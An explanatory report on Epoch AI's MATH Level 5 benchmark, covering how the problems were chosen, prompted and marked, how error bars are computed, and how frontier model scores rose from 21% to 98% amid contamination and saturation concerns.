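# Epoch AI's MATH Level 5 scores for frontier AI models

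## What MATH Level 5 is and why Epoch AI chose it

MATH Level 5 is a set of 1,324 competition mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, uses to measure how well language models do mathematics. The problems come from MATH, a larger public dataset that researchers at UC Berkeley released in 2021, and have the highest of its five difficulty ratings. A model writes out a solution to each problem and ends with an answer. Its accuracy is the share of problems it answers correctly, averaged over any repeated runs. The best models now answer almost all of the problems correctly, but the scores also cover a wide range of older and smaller models, so they are still useful for studying how quickly AI improved at mathematics and how much of the improvement came with larger training runs.

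### The Benchmarking Hub

Epoch AI dates from about 2022. Its mission, as its director describes it in *What is Epoch?* (2025), is to improve public understanding of where AI is heading, mostly by collecting data and doing research on it. On 27 November 2024 it opened the Benchmarking Hub, a public database of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Epoch AI (2024) said it built the hub because people who follow AI often have only the labs' own claims to go on. The hub started with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics) and MATH Level 5.

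Epoch AI's own testing is probably more useful for comparing models under similar conditions than for catching companies that inflate their scores. When Epoch AI later compared developers' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs, most agreed closely, and systematic exaggeration looked rare. Where scores do differ, the test settings may be enough to explain it. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected differences in the prompt and other settings, which evaluators often don't publish.

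The other benefit is coverage. A company announcing a model has little reason to retest its competitors' models from two years earlier, but the hub includes old and new models, small and large, both proprietary and open-weight (meaning anyone can download the trained parameters). Since the overhaul announced in Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), each result also links to the model's release date and, in some cases, to an estimate of its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP. These links mean the hub can support claims about trends as well as rank models.

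Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of this work. Epoch AI is not fully independent of the companies it tests, since it partnered with OpenAI to create a different mathematics benchmark. That matters less for MATH Level 5, because neither organization wrote the questions and they had been public for three years.

### What the dataset contains

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The sources include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, contests for high school students, and the AIME, a harder exam for students who do well on the AMC. The dataset is split into 7,500 problems for training models and 5,000 for testing them. Each problem belongs to one of seven subjects and comes with a worked solution. The dataset provides figures as code, so a model that reads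 only text can still attempt the problems that need them.

Every solution in the dataset ends with one final answer in a marked box. Formatting rules fix how to write the answer (probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing order of degree), so a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one without a person reading the solution. The program doesn't check the reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues printed an example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had to find the smallest value of an expression and gave the correct answer, 8, after several lines of invalid algebra.

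Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reproduces a typical Level 5 problem, which defines an unfamiliar operation, #, on pairs of numbers. The rules are that r # 0 equals r, that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, and that raising the first number by 1 raises the result by the second number plus 1. The task is to find 11 # 5. The first two rules give 0 # 5 = 5 # 0 = 5. Raising the first number from 0 to 11 takes eleven steps, each of which adds 5 + 1 = 6 to the result, so the answer is 5 + 66 = 71. The problem requires only school arithmetic, but there is no standard procedure for it, and the solver has to see that the rules allow one to start from zero and count up.

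Some Level 5 problems are more routine. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes an algebra example in which a car travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour over the round trip. The task is to find its speed on the way back. The 240-mile round trip took 5 hours and 20 minutes and the outward leg took 2 hours, so the return took 3 hours and 20 minutes, at 36 miles per hour.

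### What the level labels mean

The car problem has the top difficulty label because each problem is rated relative to others in its subject. Hendrycks and colleagues took the 1-to-5 scale from Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics online. A subject's easiest problems are at level 1 and its hardest at level 5, so a Level 5 prealgebra problem can easily be simpler than a Level 5, or even a Level 3, precalculus problem.

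Test results support this. *MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on all the Level 5 test problems except those in geometry. The table below shows the number of problems in each subject and GPT-4's accuracy on them without programming tools.

| Subject | Problems in the test set | Of these, Level 5 | GPT-4 accuracy at Level 5 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 871 | 193 | 54.9% |
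| Algebra | 1,187 | 307 | 46.6% |
| Number theory | 540 | 154 | 28.6% |
| Counting and probability | 474 | 123 | 25.2% |
| Precalculus | 546 | 135 | 7.4% |
| Intermediate algebra | 903 | 280 | 2.9% |
| Geometry | 479 | 132 | not tested |
| All | 5,000 | 1,324 | 28.7% (without geometry) |

The Level 5 counts come from Wu and colleagues, except the geometry count, which is the total of 1,324 minus the other subjects. The test-set counts come from Yoshida and colleagues, except the precalculus count. They print 564, evidently with two digits swapped, since the subjects add up to 5,000 only if the count is 546.

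GPT-4's score on Level 5 prealgebra problems was seven times its score on Level 5 precalculus problems. Models and people may find different problems difficult, but this ordering fits the remark by Hendrycks and colleagues that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus. Prealgebra and algebra make up 500 of the 1,324 Level 5 problems, or 38%, but working back from the percentages, they account for 249 of GPT-4's 342 correct answers. A middling score on MATH Level 5 may therefore mean that a model does well in the elementary subjects and very poorly in the advanced ones.

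Within a subject, the labels do seem to track difficulty. In 2021, the largest GPT-2 model got about 15% of Level 1 problems right and about 4% of Level 5 problems. The pattern is similar for a much stronger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Yoshida and colleagues collected 583 test problems that it had got wrong. Of these, 282 were Level 5 and only 14 were Level 1, although Level 5 makes up 26% of the test set.

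In January 2025 Art of Problem Solving (2025) complained to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets and models, that MATH appeared to be a wholesale copy of the problems in Alcumus, its online learning system. By 16 January the original dataset was gone from the platform, according to Inspect Evals' *MATH*, and testers had to switch to another copy. Hendrycks and colleagues had taken a different view of the rights in 2021, arguing that the problems came from the Mathematical Association of America, which had let others reuse them for decades. Whoever is right, the questions were also available online outside the dataset, so models may have seen them before.

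### How people do on it

The original paper includes a small human comparison, and its top score, 90%, is easy to misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, and the others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who scored 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and missed two problems because of small arithmetic errors.

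The researchers offered this comparison only as a rough guide. All six test-takers studied computer science, and four co-wrote the paper. With 20 questions, one mistake changes a score by 5 points. More importantly, the comparison gives no human score for Level 5 alone. The researchers drew the 20 problems at random from the whole test set, so only about five would be Level 5 on average. One of the 20 asks which number other than 15 has a square of 225. Most people would presumably do worse on Level 5 than on the mixture, at least given the same hour, but the researchers didn't measure how much worse.

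### Why this subset

Epoch AI says it began with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 because they were convenient to run, often used by researchers and practitioners, and not yet saturated. A test is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says it chose the Level 5 subset to focus on the most informative questions without running all 5,000.

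Epoch runs most models eight times on MATH Level 5. Eight runs of its 1,324 questions need 10,592 answers, while eight runs of the full test set would need 40,000, so the subset costs about 26% as much if each answer costs the same. The true saving is probably somewhat smaller, because harder problems tend to draw longer answers. But Epoch saves on every model it tests, and Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* counts more than 130 benchmark evaluations in that year alone.

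The claim that the test was unsaturated held for most models in 2024, but only barely for reasoning models, the newest kind, which are trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 279 Level 5 problems from both the training and test portions of MATH. GPT-4o scored 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65%, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model released about two months before the hub opened, scored 94%.

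### What else a tester could have used

Using only Level 5 means that Epoch's figures aren't directly comparable with most published ones, which usually cover all five levels, but it shows the differences between strong models more clearly. Suppose two models both get 98% on levels 1 to 4, and one gets 70% on Level 5 while the other gets 80%. Their scores on the full test set are 90.6% and 93.2%, a gap of less than 3 points instead of 10, and the full set costs nearly four times as much to run. Hugging Face made the same choice as Epoch when it rebuilt its own leaderboard of open models. The note on MATH in its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reads "We keep only the hardest questions."

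MATH-500, a random sample of 500 test problems, would have been cheaper to run. It comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which OpenAI researchers wanted more than the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They moved 4,500 test problems into their training set and tested only on the remaining 500. The sample has the same mix of levels as the full set, so it dilutes differences between models in the same way, and only about 132 of its problems should be Level 5. Because chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a Level 5 score from 132 problems is about three times as noisy as one from 1,324.

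MATH-500 has one advantage over Epoch's question set, which is a lower risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. OpenAI published the solutions it had collected and labelled so that others could train on them. A developer who uses that release without filtering it may be training on roughly nine in ten of Epoch's questions, but OpenAI kept the MATH-500 questions separate. This protection is only partial because people also discuss MATH test problems on public websites, as the OpenAI researchers noted.

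Changing the questions guards against contamination better. By 2024, Srivastava and colleagues had turned MATH problems into templates whose numbers a program can vary, so a memorised answer doesn't help. Writing good variants takes a lot of work. Huang and colleagues needed 12 PhD students to write and check two variants of each of 279 problems. Testers can also keep the questions private. *Challenging Human-Level Models* mentions two companies that did so, Scale AI and Vals.AI. Outsiders then can't inspect the questions or rerun the test, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

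*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced Epoch's own benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by experts, less than three weeks before the hub opened. It was not one of the hub's first two tests, and it would have been a poor starting point for a database that includes older and smaller models. A test on which most models score near zero separates them no better than one on which they all score near 100%. MATH Level 5 fell between these extremes, though its questions were public and it left the best models little room to improve. Epoch later added FrontierMath to the hub, along with a set of harder competition problems based on the AIME.

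## How Epoch AI runs and scores the test

### Asking the questions

Epoch AI tests only the chat version of each model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, it ran the Instruct release rather than the base version, which has only learned to continue text. Epoch AI must also be able to run the model, so models that their developers used only internally, such as PaLM and Gopher, have no score.

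The model receives one message per question. Epoch leaves the system prompt empty, so the model gets no standing instructions. The message begins "Solve the following math problem step by step", then gives the problem and the required answer format. Researchers call asking for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

The last line of the response must read "ANSWER:" followed by the answer. Epoch AI gives this instruction before and after the problem, and adds that the model doesn't need the `\boxed` command, which marks the final answer in MATH's own solutions. An answer in any other form gets no credit. For example, a response to the problem about the operation # that ends "so the value is 71" doesn't get the point, even though 71 is correct.

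This rule can greatly lower a weak model's score. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b, which it attributes to poor formatting. MATH Level 5 has no guessing baseline that would reveal the same problem. Mistral 7B scored 3% in Epoch's early results, and we can't tell from the score alone how far weak mathematics and bad formatting each lowered it.

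Epoch also keeps the default temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. The default depends on both the model and the service that hosts it. In Epoch AI's table of early results, Llama 3 70B scored 22% at a temperature of 0.7 through one host, and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 39% at 1.0 through another. I would guess that temperature explains little of that gap, but the two runs differed in more than the model.

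Differences between testers can be larger. GPT-4o scored 67% and o1-mini 94% on Huang and colleagues' 279 Level 5 problems, compared with 47–48% and 81% in Epoch's early table. Both the questions and the settings differed, so these figures don't show what caused the gaps, but they are a good reason not to mix scores from different testers in one ranking.

### Marking the answers

Epoch has three ways to compare a model's answer with the correct one. The first, a normalised string match, compares the text after standardising the notation. The second uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to check whether the two expressions are mathematically equal. The third uses another language model, Google's gemini-1.5-flash-002, to check whether the answers match.

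Suppose the correct answer is 5/2, stored as `\frac{5}{2}`. The three scorers should treat three ways of writing it as follows.

| Model's answer | String match | Symbolic equivalence | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac52` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `2.5` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `two and a half` | rejects | rejects | should accept |

Epoch AI uses the model judge's scores in its plots unless it notes otherwise. This suits a test whose answers include intervals, matrices and equations, which can be written in many ways. The judge is given the correct answer, so its task is much easier than solving the problem. The format rule still applies, so the judge can't give credit for an answer in the wrong format.

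The judge can also make mistakes. *CompassVerifier* (2025) tested how well general-purpose models verify answers. On mathematics, their accuracy ranged from 40% for a small Qwen model to 62% for GPT-4.1. I don't think these numbers give a realistic error rate for Epoch's judge, which was not among the models listed. Several scores are below 50%, so the test is evidently much harder than ordinary marking, where it is usually obvious whether an answer matches. But the results do show that a capable model can be an unreliable marker on difficult cases.

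If the judge made even a few errors in each direction, strong models would score too low and weak models too high. Suppose it rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. A model whose true score is 95% would lose 1.9 points and gain 0.1, so it would score about 93%. A model whose true score is 10% would score nearly 12%. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the same bias would affect every run.

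Errors can also arise when a program reads the judge's verdict. In May 2026, Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests from which Epoch adapted its code, changed its MATH task to extract the judge's final "yes" or "no" more reliably. It is unclear whether Epoch's modified version had the same weakness. The judge is also one of the ranked models, with 58% in the early table, but it has little room to favour itself because it compares each response with a fixed answer.

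### How much the marking can matter

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used the same 1,324 problems, which makes it a useful comparison. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) collected its scores for a study of how to forecast AI capabilities. Ten of the models in their table also appear in Epoch AI's early results.

| Model | Epoch AI | Hugging Face | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 1% | 57 |
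| Gemma 2 27B | 23% | 1% | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18% | 0% | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 31% | 8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23% | 19% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 9% | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7% | 9% | −2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 25% | −3 |

For seven of the ten models, the Epoch and Hugging Face scores agree to within 8 points. The other three models score close to zero on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Qwen2.5-72B scores 37 points lower than its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, on that leaderboard, but 15 points higher in Epoch's tests.

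Hugging Face's procedure differed from Epoch's at the start. It put five worked examples in the prompt and expected models to copy their closing sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In its February 2025 account of what went wrong, Hugging Face described faults at three stages:

- **Finding the answer.** The program missed correct answers that came with a different closing sentence, such as "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars".
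- **Reading it.** SymPy failed on some intervals, matrices and percentages. It cut the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 down to 0.
- **Comparing it.** The program treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

Hugging Face then wrote a new marking program, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read.

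In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked about the model's low score, and leaderboard staff replied that it wasn't following the expected answer format. I haven't found an equally direct explanation for the two Gemma models, though a format failure seems the most likely one. Marking may not account for all of Qwen's 57 points, because the prompts differed too.

Llama 3.1 70B also scored close to zero at first. The user invalid-access reported 2.72% in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* on 27 July 2024, four days after the model's release. The score later stood at 31%. When MaziyarPanahi queried that figure in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, staff said that Meta had helped them find a parsing fault, and that they had recomputed the scores from the same responses. The correction to the marking therefore seems to have added about 28 points.

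In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, staff told the user SandInTheDunes that they meant to penalise models for ignoring the examples. SandInTheDunes objected that a correct answer is what counts in practice. Staff answered that users need models that can copy a format, for instance when writing data, and that failing to do so can be a sign of overfitting to one style of answer. I think SandInTheDunes had the better case, because people read the score as a measure of mathematical ability. Following a format is a useful skill, but when a single score combines the two, readers can't tell which one a model lacks.

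The same objection applies to Epoch's rule, in a milder form. Epoch states its format, and chat models are trained to follow instructions, so they should get the format wrong less often than when they have to infer it from examples. But such a rule can still lower scores in some settings. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues used a similar "Answer:" line with Qwen3 base models and got MATH-500 scores between 20 and more than 40 points below those in Qwen's own report. Epoch avoids base models, which probably removes the worst of the problem.

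### What the error bars mean

Epoch AI runs most models eight times on this test and plots error bars of one standard error on either side of the average. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between a measured average and the true one. Epoch AI links to a paper for its method but doesn't name it. The paper is probably Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which sets out a standard way to calculate error bars for language model tests.

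Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The true average is the score the model would get on the whole supply. A measured score can miss it for two reasons: the draw may have contained unusually easy or hard questions, and the model may have been lucky or unlucky on the day. The standard error combines the two:

SE = √((V + W/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. V is the variance between questions, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. W is the average variance within a question, which measures how much the model's result varies when it repeats the same question.

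Suppose a model solves half of the 1,324 questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average is 50%. Each question's success rate is 0.4 away from that average, so V = 0.4² = 0.16. On any one question, W = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

- With one run, SE = √((0.16 + 0.09) / 1,324) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 points.
- With eight runs, SE = √((0.16 + 0.01125) / 1,324) = 0.0114, or about 1.1 points.

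Running the test eight times instead of once reduces the error by less than a fifth, because repetition only shrinks W and most of the variance in this example is in V. Even infinitely many runs would leave an error of 1.10 points, compared with 1.14 for eight runs. A single run on twice as many questions would have a smaller error of 0.97 points.

The extra runs help more if you only care about these 1,324 questions. V then drops out, and in the same example eight runs cut the error from 0.8 points to 0.3. This error estimates how much the score would move if Epoch tested the same model again.

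Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise. In the example, suppose that a temperature of zero made the model always solve the questions it used to solve 90% of the time, and never solve the others. W would fall to zero, but V would rise to 0.25, so the standard error would go back up to 1.4 points, and more runs could not reduce it. In other cases, changing the temperature would also shift the average score.

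A bar of one standard error covers the true average only about two times in three. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, which turns 1.1 points into 2.2.

Second, all models answer the same questions, so their scores share some of the same random error. If two models each have a standard error of 1.14 points, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.6 points if their scores are independent, but only 1.14 if their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. Two models with overlapping error bars may therefore still differ by more than chance would explain.

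The early results table gives no standard errors for MATH Level 5, but a rough estimate is easy to calculate. For a single run, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 58% has a standard error of 1.4 points, far too small for chance to explain its 57-point gap between the two leaderboards. At a score of 97%, the standard error is only about 0.5 points. Small marking errors, which the error bars don't include, could therefore easily matter more than chance for the best models.

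### What outsiders can check

In February 2025, Epoch AI rebuilt its testing system on Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government. It now stores the prompt, response and score for every question. It also publishes the code for each test. The published code may differ slightly from what it ran, but Epoch AI has said it plans to release the exact version used for each result.

Anyone can download the results as a spreadsheet file or fetch them with a Python library, which keeps each score linked to the model's other data. The licence allows reuse with credit.

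Epoch AI also lets the public read the models' answers for most of its own tests, after a check that keeps out bots. It says the logs for MATH Level 5 are unavailable "due to ongoing copyright discussions". The scores depend heavily on the marking, but without the logs, outsiders can't count how many answers failed on format alone or look for mistakes by the judge. They also can't compare two models question by question, which would let them estimate the difference between the models more precisely.

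Art of Problem Solving sent Hugging Face a copyright takedown request for the MATH dataset on 2 January 2025. It reported that more than 10,000 of the 12,500 problems had a text similarity score of 95 or above with problems in Alcumus, and it suspected that many of the rest were also copies, perhaps of earlier versions. It also asked Hugging Face to remove other datasets derived from MATH.

The claim covers the solutions more fully than the problems. The claimant says its staff wrote all of the solutions, but that some of the problems came from outside competitions, which had given it permission to use them. One of its examples, about a repair crew crossing a circular fountain on planks, is a problem from a 2005 MATHCOUNTS contest with a solution by one of the claimant's curriculum developers. Epoch needs only the problems and their final answers for scoring.

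In *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, Hugging Face says it disabled the dataset because of a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on removing copied material from websites. Epoch doesn't say who its own discussions are with or whether they concern this complaint, so it's unclear whether the takedown is why the logs are missing.

Others can still rerun the test on another copy of the dataset. But checking one of Epoch's eight-run averages would require paying for 10,592 new answers, and is possible only while the model and the judge are still available.

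## How scores rose from one model release to the next

### The record scores

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 21% of the MATH Level 5 questions correctly, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered 98%. The table shows the main steps between them, with the percentage and approximate number of the 1,324 questions that each model got wrong.

| Model | Release | Accuracy | Errors | Questions wrong |
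|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 21% | 79% | 1,050 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 36% | 64% | 850 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 48% | 52% | 690 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 81% | 19% | 250 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | about 95% | about 5% | 65 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 25 |

The scores up to o1-mini are in Epoch AI's early table. The o3-mini score is less well supported because it comes from a chart by BOND, an investment firm, which credits Epoch's May 2025 data. The chart also gives 93% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Epoch AI writes that R1 trailed o3-mini by 2 points, which fits the chart but doesn't confirm either score. The table also leaves out OpenAI's o1, which probably held the record for some weeks from December 2024, and any other models that may have held it between o3-mini and GPT-5.

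GPT-5 still led in 2026, with GPT-5 mini just behind at 97.9%, although newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were by then at the top of the hub's other tests. The newer models would very probably have done about as well as GPT-5 on this test, so Epoch had probably stopped running it on most new releases. It's unclear which model Epoch tested last.

Accuracy rose little after January 2025, with GPT-5 scoring only 3 points higher than o3-mini. But that gain removed more than 60% of the remaining errors, about the same proportion as the 33-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-mini. Epoch AI makes a similar point in its comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, noting that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. The error rate is probably more useful than accuracy to someone who wants to rely on a model's answers, though when it is below about 5%, some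 of the errors may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

### Reasoning models

Between June 2023 and May 2024, the record score rose by about 2.5 points a month. It then rose by 33 points in four months, as OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that growth in training compute also raises scores, but the timing suggests that most of this jump came from training models to reason at length.

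Reasoning training didn't help every model equally. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on the same day as o1-mini, scored only 68%. An update of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, came out twelve days later and scored 67%.

OpenAI's o1-mini probably outscored o1-preview because it specialises in mathematics. It also led on a mock AIME, another mathematics test, where Epoch AI measured 45% for o1-mini at medium effort and 31% for o1-preview. But on GPQA Diamond, the science test, o1-preview led by 70% to 61%. So o1-mini's 81% on Level 5 doesn't look like a fluke of those questions, but it does overstate how far OpenAI's models had come in general.

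### Small and updated models

Smaller models quickly caught up with larger ones. GPT-4o mini scored 48% in July 2024, the same as the full GPT-4o released two months earlier. Google's small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 23% in May 2024 to 58% in September, 10 points above GPT-4o.

Most of this catching up was specific to mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o mini remained 9 points behind GPT-4o, and the September version of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 8 points higher than the May version, compared with 35 points higher on MATH Level 5. Google trained Flash partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The larger model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose MATH Level 5 score rose from 36% to 67% between its February and September versions. The developers may also have added more mathematical training data, which would help with this kind of test.

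Some updated versions scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 15% to 11% between its November 2023 and January 2024 versions, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 36% to 34%. The GPT-4 Turbo drop could be chance, since a single run at that level has a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo drop probably isn't. Identifying a score therefore requires the version date as well as the product name.

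### Open-weight models and models from outside the US

Phi-4, the best open-weight model when Microsoft released it in December 2024, scored 29 points below the closed model o1 in Epoch's evaluation. A month later DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight, came within 2 points of o3-mini.

In July 2024 the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 45%, 3 points below GPT-4o. The gap widened to 23 points in September, between o1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, and then to 29 points between o1 and Phi-4. Both Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4 were ordinary chat models. The gap nearly closed with R1, which was a reasoning model. The open-weight developers therefore seem to have been about four months late with reasoning models, rather than far behind in general.

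The gap between US and non-US models followed almost the same course as the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best US models consistently scored above the best models from elsewhere until R1 narrowed the gap. Since R1 is both Chinese and open-weight, it narrowed both gaps, and the two comparisons shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The 2-point gap probably also understates how far R1 was behind, because gaps shrink when two models both score near the top of a test, even if one is clearly better. R1's error rate was 7% against 5%, so it got about 40% more questions wrong. On the harder mock AIME, R1 scored 53%, while o3-mini scored 64% at medium effort and 77% at high effort. Epoch AI adds that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, which would make scores understate the distance between open and closed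 models.

### How much of the rise is real skill

Epoch AI warns that contamination may have inflated scores on its benchmarks in general. It singles out MATH Level 5 because many models have had extra training on mathematical content that may overlap with the benchmark.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues wrote a simple and a hard variant of each of their Level 5 problems. Both variants change little of the wording, but the original method of solution works only on the simple one. For example, a question about a quadratic equation might get new coefficients in its simple variant and become a cubic in its hard variant, which the quadratic formula can't solve.

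On the hard variants, o1-mini's score fell by 16 points, from 94% to 78%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell by 13. Some models kept applying the method that suited the original problem. The researchers regard this as a form of memorisation, though a model can do it without having stored any answers.

It is hard to say how much of the 16-point gap is due to memorisation, because problems that need a new method may simply be harder, for people too. Even if memorisation explained the whole gap, o1-mini's 78% on the hard variants would still be above GPT-4o's 67% on the originals, so a good part of the jump to reasoning models would remain.

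The evidence that a particular model saw test questions in training can be stronger. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 question and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly for about 55% of the questions, compared with about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions published after the Qwen model's release, its rate fell to zero. This is very hard to explain unless the model had seen the MATH-500 questions in training.

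Epoch tested a different model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 58% on MATH Level 5. It scored 8% on the mock AIME, while the September version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also scored 58% on MATH Level 5, got 16%. We would expect such a gap if contamination had raised Qwen's Level 5 score, but the mock AIME is a short test, so the 8-point difference could be chance. Even if we know that a model saw a question in training, we can't tell from that alone how many extra points it gained.

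Newer competitions are a better check on the best models. Epoch AI compared models on the 2025 AIME, US olympiad and International Mathematical Olympiad, using only that year's problems to limit contamination. It sorted the problems on a difficulty scale on which the first 13 of the 15 AIME problems are rated 2 to 5. Several public models scored above 95% at each of those ratings. GPT-5 scored 69% on the last two AIME problems, which are rated 6, and solved each at least once in four attempts.

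MATH Level 5 draws on the AIME and on easier contests, so a model that can do new AIME problems this well could score in the high nineties without having memorised old ones. The samples are small (only four problems at rating 6), and the models came out after some of the contests, so a little leakage is possible. In the 2025 analysis, no model had solved any problems at rating 9, the hardest that Epoch covered.

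Models have since moved well beyond competition problems and into research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The rise from 21% to 98% therefore mostly reflects real skill in the strongest models. A middling score from 2024 is weaker evidence of skill, especially if the developer had trained the model heavily on mathematics.

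### Wrong answers in the answer key

GPT-5 missed about 25 of the 1,324 questions in an average run. It may have solved some of these correctly but lost the point because the stored answer was wrong. Epoch has not given an error rate for the stored answers in MATH Level 5, but if GPT-5 never gave the same wrong answer as the key, at most about 25 of them, or 1.9%, are wrong.

Scores could exceed that limit. A model that has memorised the dataset could get credit for repeating a wrong answer, and the model judge could wrongly accept or reject answers. Still, there is little room left for improvement. If 15 of the 25 answers were faulty, GPT-5 would really be failing on only 10 questions, and no model could properly score above 98.9%.

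Another evaluator's results give a further reason not to read much into scores at this level. Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists GPT-5 at 96.0%, about 2 points below its score on Epoch's test, even though the MATH-500 questions are easier on average, with only about a quarter at Level 5. Chance could account for some of the difference, since MATH-500 is a smaller test, but the prompt, the marking or faulty answers probably account for the rest. Any of these can affect a score by more than the 0.3 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

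### Saturation and the harder tests

Vals AI has stopped running MATH-500 on new models because it is saturated. The top score in January 2026 was 96.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI described MATH Level 5 as "now reaching saturation" when explaining why it added the mock AIME. But in May 2026, its page about MATH Level 5 still listed "it's not yet saturated by current models" as a reason for choosing the test, which Epoch had evidently not updated.

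Leading models had more room to improve on the mock AIME than on MATH Level 5. GPT-4o scored 6%, o3-mini 77% and GPT-5 91%, the last two at high effort. GPT-5 therefore beat o3-mini by 14 points, compared with 3 on MATH Level 5. GPT-5.2 has since scored 96%, so the mock AIME was useful for comparing leading models only a little longer than MATH Level 5 was.

Epoch then added FrontierMath, where the same step raised the score from 11% to 27%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that 43% of those questions had errors, so a model could properly score at most about 57%. Epoch now has a second version of the test, and in September 2026 it announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems for AI systems to prove or disprove.

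### What an easy test adds to the ECI

Epoch still uses MATH Level 5 as one of 59 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale even if they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses one scale for all abilities mainly because that was simplest. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the benchmark scores determine all other values.

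Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its score on a test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope of the test's score curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise around that point and the sooner they flatten out near 100%.

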